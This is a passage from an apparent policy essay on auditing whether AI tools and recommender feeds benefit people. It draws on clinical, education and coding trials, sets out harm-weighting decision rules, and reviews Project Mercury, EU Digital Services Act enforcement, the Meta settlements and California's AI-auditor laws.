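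A separate randomised trial made patients' health the main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 of their patients for 14 days in 2025. Experts again preferred the records of officers who had the tool, with 74% higher odds of rating the diagnosis as appropriate and 71% higher odds for the treatment plan.

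Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, and the results are consistent with either a small benefit or none.

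Better records did not lead to clearly better health, possibly because the tool improved officers' notes more than the care they gave. The experts judged the records, and a prompt to write down a follow-up plan improves a record whether or not the patient understands the plan. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs was no more accurate in the AI group, although the numbers were small.

Officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the officer's choice about whether to follow it was justified in only 28% of cases.

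Most patients were also going to get better anyway, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. With so few failures to prevent, even a worthwhile effect is hard to detect. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, roughly what Agweyu and colleagues estimated, would take about 10,800 patients in each group, and more if we account for similar results among patients of the same officer. Detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

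Fourteen days is also too short to measure some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have missed it "on any other day". If she is right, the child may have gained years of healthy life, but a child sent home with an undetected defect might not have counted as a treatment failure two weeks later. One case can't show how often this happens, or how often a bad warning leads an officer to make a mistake, but it is a reason to follow patients with serious conditions for longer.

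The tool cost about four cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and running the rest of the system, while spending on antibiotics fell by about fifteen cents.

### Whether pupils can manage without the tool

During the earlier Penda study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had the tool. Korom and colleagues think the officers were learning, but they may instead have learned to write notes that the tool approved of. Taking the tool away for a week and having experts observe the consultations would help distinguish the two explanations. Agweyu and colleagues worry that clinicians who rely on automated reasoning could lose their skills.

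The main question about a tool for pupils is whether they can later do the work without it, because homework is meant to teach them to do something they couldn't do before. This question may be secondary for clinicians, who can keep using the tool. A score from a practice session with a chatbot measures the pupil and the chatbot together, so an auditor needs a test that the pupil takes without the chatbot.

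Suppose a school randomly assigns pupils to practise algebra with a textbook, with a chatbot that gives answers, or with a chatbot that only gives hints. A month later they all take the same test without help. These scores are invented:

| | Practice score | Test score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 50 | 50 |
| Chatbot that gives answers | 80 | 42 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 65 | 58 |

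Pupils who used the chatbot that gives answers scored highest during practice and lowest on the test. They didn't have to work out the next step themselves, so they got less practice at it. The two chatbots could run on the same model and be equally accurate, so an audit of the model's algebra would not distinguish them.

If pupils in such a trial enjoy the hints and practise for twice as long, the better test result may come from the extra time. A school would still want to know that, but a teacher who sets a fixed hour of homework would need a trial that kept practice time equal. The test should also come long enough after the practice to measure what pupils remember. A school thinking of using the chatbot to replace teachers' time would need to compare it with a teacher.

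If these pupils will always have a chatbot, a test without one may measure some skills they won't need. Few people need to do long division by hand, for example. But a person who can't do any algebra will struggle to notice when the chatbot has set up the wrong equation. The auditor could test pupils both alone and with a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes, and report both results.

### Forecast and measured speed in software work

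Programmers can be badly wrong about whether a tool helps them, even though they should be better judges than pupils, since they know their work and can see how long it takes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this in an early 2025 trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which of them could be done with AI.

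change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Because the developers defined the tasks first, AI couldn't improve the result by splitting one job into several or producing more lines of code. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average forecasts and results were equivalent to:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
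| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The measured slowdown was 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even after doing the work, the developers thought AI had saved them time. The sample was small, and it was unusual because the developers knew their large projects very well and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. The result is also dated, since most of them were using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind the models programmers use now.

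Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

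The researchers think AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that these figures are a poor guide to how much. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 may have made this worse. Some developers also found it hard to report their hours when they did other work while an AI agent was running.

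Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the earlier trial gives a reason to distrust the answers. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some low-value tasks quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher may now build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but she would never have spent a week on it. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

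A newer design compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot on one task, and it didn't compare either model with working without AI.

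### More code without more users

Finishing a task sooner doesn't mean anyone gets better software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases.

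The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. MIT Sloan likewise reports that downloads and reviews did not keep pace with releases.

Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. In their model, AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. A simple version with one step and equal weights shows what that implies:

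output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Raising code by 180%, to 2.8, raises output to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26, because reviewers would still have the same number of hours.

The study was not randomised, and people may adopt an AI tool just as they start an ambitious project, which would make the tool look more powerful than it is. The researchers found no sign that adopters were already becoming more active than their matches, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. These checks don't make the comparison as strong as random assignment, but this bias would more easily explain the size of the increase in code than why the increase shrinks before it reaches users.

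Use may have stayed flat because the extra apps are poor or because people haven't found them yet. Use is also only a proxy for benefit. An app that reminds one man to take his heart pills may be worth more than a game with thousands of users. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, and we can't tell from them whether programmers finished work earlier.

### How these tools differ from feeds

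In medicine, education and programming, an auditor can name an outcome that most people accept. Feeds have fewer such outcomes, and they also differ in how soon an effect appears and who is harmed by a bad one.

| | Outcome most people accept | When it shows | Who pays if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tools | Better health, longer life | Days for an infection, years for cancer | Patients, and whoever funds their care |
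| Homework tools | Skill without the tool | The next exam, or later | Pupils |
| Coding tools | Working software that people use | Hours for a task, months for use | Employers, and users of faulty software |
| Recommender feeds | Little beyond sleep and severe harm | A night for sleep, years for beliefs | Viewers and the people around them |

An employer who buys a coding tool has a reason to care whether it works, because the employer also pays the programmers' wages. The company behind the video app sells advertising, so it has less reason to care about a viewer's lost sleep. But the employer's incentive protects people only if the buyer can tell whether the tool works. The developers in METR's first trial could not tell that the tool was slowing them down, and would probably have renewed a subscription to it.

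Even when people agree on which outcome matters, it can be hard to measure. The Kenyan researchers knew what they wanted to count but couldn't enrol the 100,000 patients they would have needed. A large video platform could assign that many viewers to two versions of its feed in an afternoon. It could start by measuring sleep, an outcome most people already agree matters.

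## From measured effects to a verdict

Suppose 1,000 people use the video app for a year, and an auditor somehow knows how each would have fared without it. On the 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale, 700 are 0.10 points better off with the app, 280 are 0.05 points worse off, and 20 are 2.0 points worse off.

(700 × 0.10) − (280 × 0.05) − (20 × 2.0) = 70 − 14 − 40 = +16

The total is positive and most users gain, but twenty people have each lost a fifth of the whole scale.

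A trial could not show this split directly, because it can only put bounds on the share of people harmed. It would estimate the average effect, +0.016 points per user, but detecting an effect that small would take about 245,000 people in each group if scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Even with perfect data, the auditor would still have to decide whether the 700 small gains justify the 20 large losses.

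### How much more harm should count

Many people think it is worse to cause a loss than to fail to provide an equal gain. Richens and colleagues express this as a harm-penalised utility:

harm-penalised utility = utility − λ × harm

Here λ is the decision-maker's aversion to harm. Utility already includes each loss once, so a unit of harm counts 1 + λ times in all. The app does 70 units of benefit and 54 of harm, so compared with no app:

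weighted total = 70 − (1 + λ) × 54

If λ is 0, the total is +16. If λ is 0.5, so that harm counts one and a half times as much as benefit, the total is −11. The verdict changes from positive to negative when harm counts more than 70/54, or about 1.3, times as much as benefit. In their drug-dosing example, Richens and colleagues tried λ values of 10 and 100, because medicine demands a high ratio of benefit to harm. With a λ of 10, the app's total would be −524.

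There is no agreed value for λ, so the auditor should report the weight at which the verdict changes. A reader who thinks harm should count double can then see that the app fails by her standard.

The penalty differs from risk aversion because it applies only to losses the system causes. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and finds a trade certain to add $10 to her return. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade and instead shrinks or cancels the investment, because it penalises all variation in her return, including variation due to the market. An auditor who penalised the app for every unhappy user would make a similar mistake, since some of them would have been unhappy anyway.

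Weighting harm more heavily also favours whatever is already in place. Suppose the app is running and a regulator considers withdrawing it. Withdrawal would harm the 700 users who gained from the app and benefit the other 300. At a weight of 1.5, the total for withdrawal is 54 − (1.5 × 70) = −51. With this weight, both launching and withdrawing the app would do more harm than good, so the auditor has to say which decision the verdict is about.

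### Four decision rules

The table applies four rules to the app, with invented thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net total | Above 0 | Passes at +16, or fails at −11 if harm counts 1.5 times |
| Ceiling on severe harm | At most 1% of users lose a point or more | Fails, at 2% |
| No group made worse off | Adults and teenagers each gain on average | Depends on who the twenty are |
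| Profile | None | Separate scores, no overall verdict |

The unweighted net total treats everyone's gains and losses alike, and a trial can estimate it. The British government uses a version called the WELLBY method, in which analysts estimate a policy's effect on life satisfaction and convert it into money, according to the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, so the app would produce 16 WELLBYs.

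If gains and losses are simply added up, enough small gains can outweigh any loss. Twenty users who each gain 0.10 cancel out one who loses 2.0. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle from the philosopher Norcross. If a headache does any harm at all, some number of headaches must add up to more harm than one premature death, a conclusion most people refuse to accept. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Some people would reject those cars even though they save lives overall. Even HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, doesn't rely on totals alone. Its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) rejects fixed thresholds for the ratio of benefits to costs and says that a ratio below one is not automatically poor value.

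A ceiling on severe harm prevents small pleasures from outweighing a disaster. Koopman and Widen defend a similar approach, in which a system is acceptably safe only if it meets a set of constraints, including low total risk. But harms just below the threshold don't count toward the ceiling. If severe harm starts at a loss of one point, an app that made twenty users lose 0.99 points each would pass. A ceiling can also block a system that prevents more severe harm than it causes, so the auditor should count only the severe cases beyond those that would occur under the baseline.

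The third rule protects people whose losses would be hidden by the overall average. Suppose 100 of the users are teenagers, and all twenty of the worst-affected users are among them. If the other effects are spread evenly, teenagers lose 0.335 points on average while adults gain 0.055, so the app fails. If the twenty are spread evenly too, both groups gain 0.016 and the app passes. The result depends heavily on how the auditor defines the groups, because with small enough groups almost every product makes at least one of them worse off.

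Beckers and colleagues propose a softer version. The analyst lists the groups that need protection in advance, sums the harm to individuals, and adds a penalty if a listed group's average harm exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount. In the example, the average harm is 0.405 for teenagers and 0.054 for all users. A penalty of 20 for a gap of more than 0.1 would lower the app's total from +16 to −4. The size of the penalty is as open to dispute as λ.

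A profile avoids these disputes by giving no total. An *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) is a profile that lists a system's benefits and risks together. One card covers a system that helps officials assess applications for social benefits such as housing. The card lists closer monitoring of applicants' finances and personal lives as one of the risks.

The main argument for a profile is that cultural, economic and psychological effects have no common unit, as in ISO/IEC's example of the nearly lost language. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to express effects in money where they can, to use other numbers for the rest where they can, and to describe whatever remains in words.

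A profile settles whether to launch the app only when every row favors the same decision. Otherwise, whoever decides is trading some effects off against others, even if nobody writes the trade-off down. A company can also advertise the best row and ignore the rest.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, combine several of these rules. They would ordinarily approve an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

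1. The total effect on flourishing, compared with what would have happened otherwise, is positive.
2. No important dimension, such as health or relationships, falls below an agreed level.
3. No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
5. The system does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

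In one hypothetical example, a company's new AI tools raise output by 15% and cut errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The conditions would require the company to redesign the work before expanding the system.

The video app meets the first condition and probably fails the fourth, since a modest change in the weight reverses the result. It would fail the fifth if the company could recognise the twenty users and keep them off the app, because the total for everyone else would be +56. The fifth condition is the most useful because it prompts auditors to look for a remedy. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated their weights or tested the framework in a field trial. Requiring all five conditions could also exclude systems that do a lot of good, so an auditor should report what people would lose if the system were refused.

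### Who has to prove what

A trial of the app with 2,000 people in each group might estimate the average effect at +0.016 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.09 to +0.12. Suppose everyone agrees that an average loss of 0.05 would matter. If critics have to prove harm, the app stays on sale, because the interval includes zero. If the company has to rule out a loss of 0.05, the app fails, because the interval extends to −0.09. Since the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof, the auditor should decide that before the trial.

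Makers of automated vehicles already carry much of this burden. Under the safety standard UL 4600, the manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Koopman and Widen note that this lets the manufacturer define "safe". They would require the case to show that the vehicle meets a set of constraints, including the requirements of other people it affects.

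There is a good argument for treating a large video platform the same way. It has the data and can run a big trial cheaply, whereas its critics can't. If the critics have to prove harm, the company also has a reason to run small trials or none. The argument is weaker for a therapy chatbot offered to people who would otherwise wait six months, because demanding more proof leaves them without help. It would be reasonable to demand the most proof from the developer when the possible harm is severe or permanent, and less when delay would hurt people and they can easily stop using the system.

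Lakens's *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* uses an example to show what researchers can conclude from a null result. Two groups of 15 people differ in average mood by 0.32 points, and the researchers regard a difference under 0.5 as too small to matter. The 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so they can't rule out a difference that matters, and the result is inconclusive. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval narrows to between −0.498 and −0.142, so they can say that a difference exists but is too small to matter.

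This suggests a way to report the app's average effect, if 0.05 is the smallest change that matters in either direction:

| 90% interval for the average effect | Finding |
|---|---|
| Entirely above +0.05 | Beneficial on average |
| Entirely below −0.05 | Harmful on average |
| Entirely between −0.05 and +0.05 | No average effect large enough to matter |
| Anything else | Undecided |

With 20,000 people in each group, the interval for the app would run from about −0.02 to just under +0.05, so the auditor could report that the app had no average effect large enough to matter. But 400 people in the app group would each have lost two points, so the auditor would still need to test separately for severe harm.

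### The smallest effect that matters

Anvari and Lakens point out that choosing the smallest effect of interest beforehand lets researchers work out how many people they need to study and makes it possible to show that no meaningful effect exists.

*Validity of the Anchor in Estimating the Smallest Subjectively Experienced Difference* examines a method for estimating the smallest change in a score that people notice. People report how much they feel they have changed, and researchers compare their answers with the changes in their scores. If people who say they feel "a little worse" have dropped by an average of 0.3 points more than people who report no change, a loss of about 0.3 points would be the smallest that people notice.

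By that standard, none of the 700 users who gained 0.10 would notice the improvement. Beckers and colleagues let the analyst define a band of outcomes that count as neither harm nor benefit, so an auditor could disregard such gains. A birthday present worth between $15 and $20, for instance, might be neither mean nor generous. If the band for the app extended 0.15 points either side of each user's baseline, the gains of the 700 and the losses of the 280 would not count. The other 20 users would each be 1.85 points below the band, for a total of −37.

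An auditor needs separate thresholds for individual effects and the average effect, with reasons for both, because a tiny average loss can hide severe harm to a few people. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) likewise recommends that measurement designers justify how large a harm or benefit must be to matter in a given setting.

### Whose benefit, and whose weights

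So far the total covers only users. Suppose 50 creators gain 0.2 points each because they find an audience through the app, and 300 friends and relatives lose 0.1 points each because users are on their phones at dinner. The total becomes 16 + 10 − 30 = −4. HM Treasury tells officials to count effects on everyone in the United Kingdom, including people a policy isn't aimed at, and to consider who gains and who loses.

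The company's profit benefits its owners, but it belongs on a separate line from the total. Otherwise, an app could pass because it makes money from the habits that hurt its users. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) raises two relevant questions: how far the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, and whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure. In this case, the twenty worst-affected users lose on balance, while the company chooses the ranking and keeps the advertising revenue.

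In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that audits should report who gains, who bears the errors and costs, who chose the system's objective, and what would happen without automation. An audit of a welfare office's budget, for example, would record any money an AI system saved but not any extra time applicants spent gathering documents and appealing against mistakes.

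The choice of objective can also determine who benefits. American health systems selected patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted future costs rather than medical need. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on comparably ill white patients, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

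Ragnedda and Ruiu would give affected communities a say in such objectives before a system is deployed. Those communities could also help set the weights. An auditor could ask a panel of users, parents and creators how many people would have to gain 0.10 points to justify one person losing 2.0. An answer of 20 means that harm and benefit count equally, and an answer of 30 means that harm counts 1.5 times as much. The app passes if the answer is below about 26 and fails if it is above. If 35 members of a panel of 50 gave a number above that threshold, the auditor could report that 70% of the panel would reject the app, without choosing a single weight.

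Panels can overlook rare harms. *ECHO* (2025) has people read a short scenario and each pick at most two harms from a list, and generally keeps the harms that at least half of them picked. This filters out idiosyncratic answers, but it could also remove a harm that only a minority recognise. If an app badly hurts 2% of its users, a random panel of 50 users would include one of them on average, so the auditor should deliberately recruit more of them and report their answers separately.

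The panel should answer before anyone sees the results. Once the company knows that the verdict changes at 1.3, it has a reason to argue for 1.2, and its critics have a reason to argue for 1.4.

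## Who audits, with what access and under what law

An independent panel can't weigh results that a company never publishes. The people best placed to measure the video app's effects work for its owner, whose managers decide whether a study continues and who sees it. Outsiders are usually freer to publish but have much less data.

| Who audits | What they can see | Who pays them, and for what | What they can publish |
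|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | Nearly everything, including past experiments | The company, to improve the product | What managers approve |
| Audit firms | What a contract, law or settlement opens to them | Usually the audited company, for an opinion on whether it meets set requirements | Often only a summary, with the full report going to the company and a regulator |
| Regulators | Whatever they have the legal power to demand | The public or a levy on companies, to find breaches of the law | Their findings, minus business secrets |
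| Academics | Public posts, donated data, sometimes company data | Universities and grant-makers, to find something new | Nearly everything, unless they have signed an agreement |
| Users | Their own feeds and their own lives | Nobody | Anything, but without a comparison group |

None of these people has the job of finding out whether users are better off. Company researchers could do it most easily, and Project Mercury is a disputed example of what can happen when they try.

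### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook. The study came to light in November 2025, when American school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google filed a brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Their lawyers had obtained Meta's documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records.

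According to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One staff researcher allegedly wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another allegedly worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025) adds that staff assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid.

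Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In posts reported by IBTimes UK (*Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*), he called the study a pilot for a larger project and said it had found only that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

Both sides agree that the study took place, that at least some participants felt better, and that Meta stopped it. They disagree about why Meta stopped it and what the improvement means. When the story broke, Meta's documents on the study were not public, so outsiders could not check how many people took part or how large the effects were.

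Stone's objection is a reasonable point about method, since expectations can affect people's answers. But participants who thought Facebook was bad for them may also have been right. A larger study could help separate the two explanations by first asking people what they expected. A flawed pilot is usually a reason to run a better study, so the objection better explains why Meta didn't publish the pilot than why the work ended. In Meta's favour, it also took part in Allcott and colleagues' much larger trial that year, and the published results show a small improvement in mood.

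The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury would contradict that statement only if it had studied enough teenage girls, since a study of adults can't show how Facebook affects girls that age.

Later rulings have not settled the dispute. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, a federal judge refused to end one school district's case without a trial. The ruling means a jury could reasonably find for the district, but it does not establish that Mercury's findings were sound. In July 2026, IBTimes UK noted that no trial had yet tested the claims about Mercury.

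The case could discourage other companies from looking for harm, because litigants can obtain such studies in discovery. While this research is voluntary, a company that does it takes a legal risk that a rival can avoid by not doing it. This is a good argument for making the research compulsory.

### A year under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of this work compulsory. It has applied in full since February 2024, as Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, recounts. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If the video app were that large, its company would have to do the following each year:

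1. Assess the "systemic risks" of the app, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and consider how the recommender contributes to them.
2. Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as changing the ranking.
3. Pay an independent firm to audit its compliance and give an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.
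4. If the opinion is not fully positive, state within a month how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.
5. Publish the assessment and the audit report within three months of receiving the report, with confidential information removed.

The company must also assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to affect them critically.

Researchers can get data through a separate process. A national regulator can approve academics who are independent of commercial interests, and the platform must then give them the data they need to study systemic risks. The academics must publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

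Researchers can request the results of experiments that a platform has already run, but they can't make it run new ones. If a video company has never asked its viewers how they sleep, researchers can't get that information by requesting it.

The required audit is also narrower than a benefit audit, because even a strict auditor would not have to ask whether the app does its viewers any good. Suppose the company writes that autoplay may reduce sleep and adds a reminder at midnight. A lenient auditor could give a positive opinion after confirming that the assessment and the reminder exist. A stricter one would ask whether the reminder works, because the law requires effective measures, and the Chinese bedtime campaign shows why that matters.

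### The Commission's cases on addictive design

The European Commission enforces the Act's strictest rules, and in February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken them. Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law* reports that the Commission thought TikTok's risk assessment had not adequately addressed harm to users' physical and mental health, and that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

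TikTok called this description of its platform "categorically false". The company has the right to reply, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides, according to TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*. A fine can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that TikTok's parent company reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

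The Commission issued similar preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram in July. It wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026). In November, it told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed keeps serving the same kind of video. TikTok rejected those findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

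When the Commission announced the February finding, its spokesman said that TikTok was the platform 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU used most after midnight, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it. These figures don't show how long the children would sleep without TikTok, or whether they would stay up using another app.

That would be a serious gap in a benefit audit. But the Commission can act if TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risk properly, without proving that TikTok made anyone ill. This places much of the burden on the company that holds the data.

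Isola points out that "addictive design" still has no precise definition, and argues that it arises from how a service combines features, data and algorithms. That view is sensible, since infinite scroll might do little harm in a list of recipes, but it makes compliance hard for a company to judge. A measured target, such as the share of 13-year-olds still watching after midnight on school nights, would give the company and its auditors something to check.

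### Verdicts and a settlement in the United States

In the United States, much of the pressure has come from lawsuits. The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement* reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for $6 million after finding that features of their platforms had contributed to a young user's mental health problems. Within hours, a jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, also found against Meta. That jury awarded $375 million, and a judge later added more than $500 million and ordered changes to Meta's products for young users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). Meta is appealing both cases.

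Some cases end before they reach a jury. In July, a Florida teenager dropped his suit against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

A jury in a case like the one in Los Angeles decides whether a product contributed to one person's illness, not how many other people it harmed or helped. Trials help auditors mainly by revealing internal evidence. One Meta document cited in Los Angeles showed that only 1.1% of teenagers used its optional daily limit. Even if the limit gave each of them an extra half hour of sleep, the average gain across all teenagers would be about 20 seconds.

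Turning such tools on by default would reach many more people. In August, a former Meta data scientist told a jury in Oakland that the company had rejected a proposal to do this with Instagram's break reminder because of its core metrics (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*).

The Oakland case, brought by four states, ended in less than ten days when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports payments of between $12.19 billion and $17.21 billion. The higher figure depends on whether Meta's rivals accept similar obligations. For the first five years, users under 18 will have a combined two-hour daily limit on Facebook and Instagram, which a parent can change. Meta will also block them from most of both platforms between midnight and 6 a.m.

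Under Meta's settlement on teen social media, an independent auditor will have unusually wide access. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta and a committee of attorneys general must agree on the auditor, who can see raw data and internal documents, speak to staff, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

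PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that the auditor will assess both how Meta introduces the safety features and how effective they are. This brings the work closer to a benefit audit, depending on what "effective" means. Counting how many teenagers reach the two-hour limit will show only whether the software works. To find out whether the limit helps teenagers sleep more, the auditor needs to compare them with similar people who don't have it. Meta could make this possible by introducing the limit in randomly chosen places first. If it starts everywhere at once, the auditor could compare 17-year-olds with people who have just turned 18, although many people that age are also leaving school or home, which could affect their sleep.

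The public will see less than the auditor. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) says summaries of the findings will be public. But Jeff Allen, of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* says a new research foundation will separately receive data from users who consent.

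The auditor serves for five years, while most of Meta's obligations last ten. The privacy group EPIC calls the new commitments an improvement, but says most of them resemble duties that a growing number of states already impose. Many also overlap with protections that Meta says it already offers.

### California's rules for auditors and chatbots

In September 2026, California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains the two laws. Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or carries out a covered audit in the state must register from January 2029. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. They can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client within the previous 12 months. Their reports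 must describe the audit's limitations.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires a company to have an audit. A company may still want one, because the audit would be relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sued over harm from its model.

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". The new rules should help with that, but the audits they cover assess whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. If no state law protects adults from losing sleep to a feed, the video app could pass such an audit even if its adult viewers slept an hour less.

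Two other new laws deal with children. AB 1709 prohibits addictive features on covered platforms for users under 16, and SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. An auditor could use simulated children to test whether a companion chatbot encourages self-harm, but only a study of real children could show whether a lonely child who talks to it for six months ends up with more friends or fewer.

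### Published holdouts and common standards

The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes requiring platforms to publish the aggregate results of their year-long holdouts and let an independent third party audit them. Platforms would also disclose the metrics they use to judge the teams that design their recommenders. An auditor who knows that the video company rewards a team for longer sessions has a good idea of where to look for harm.

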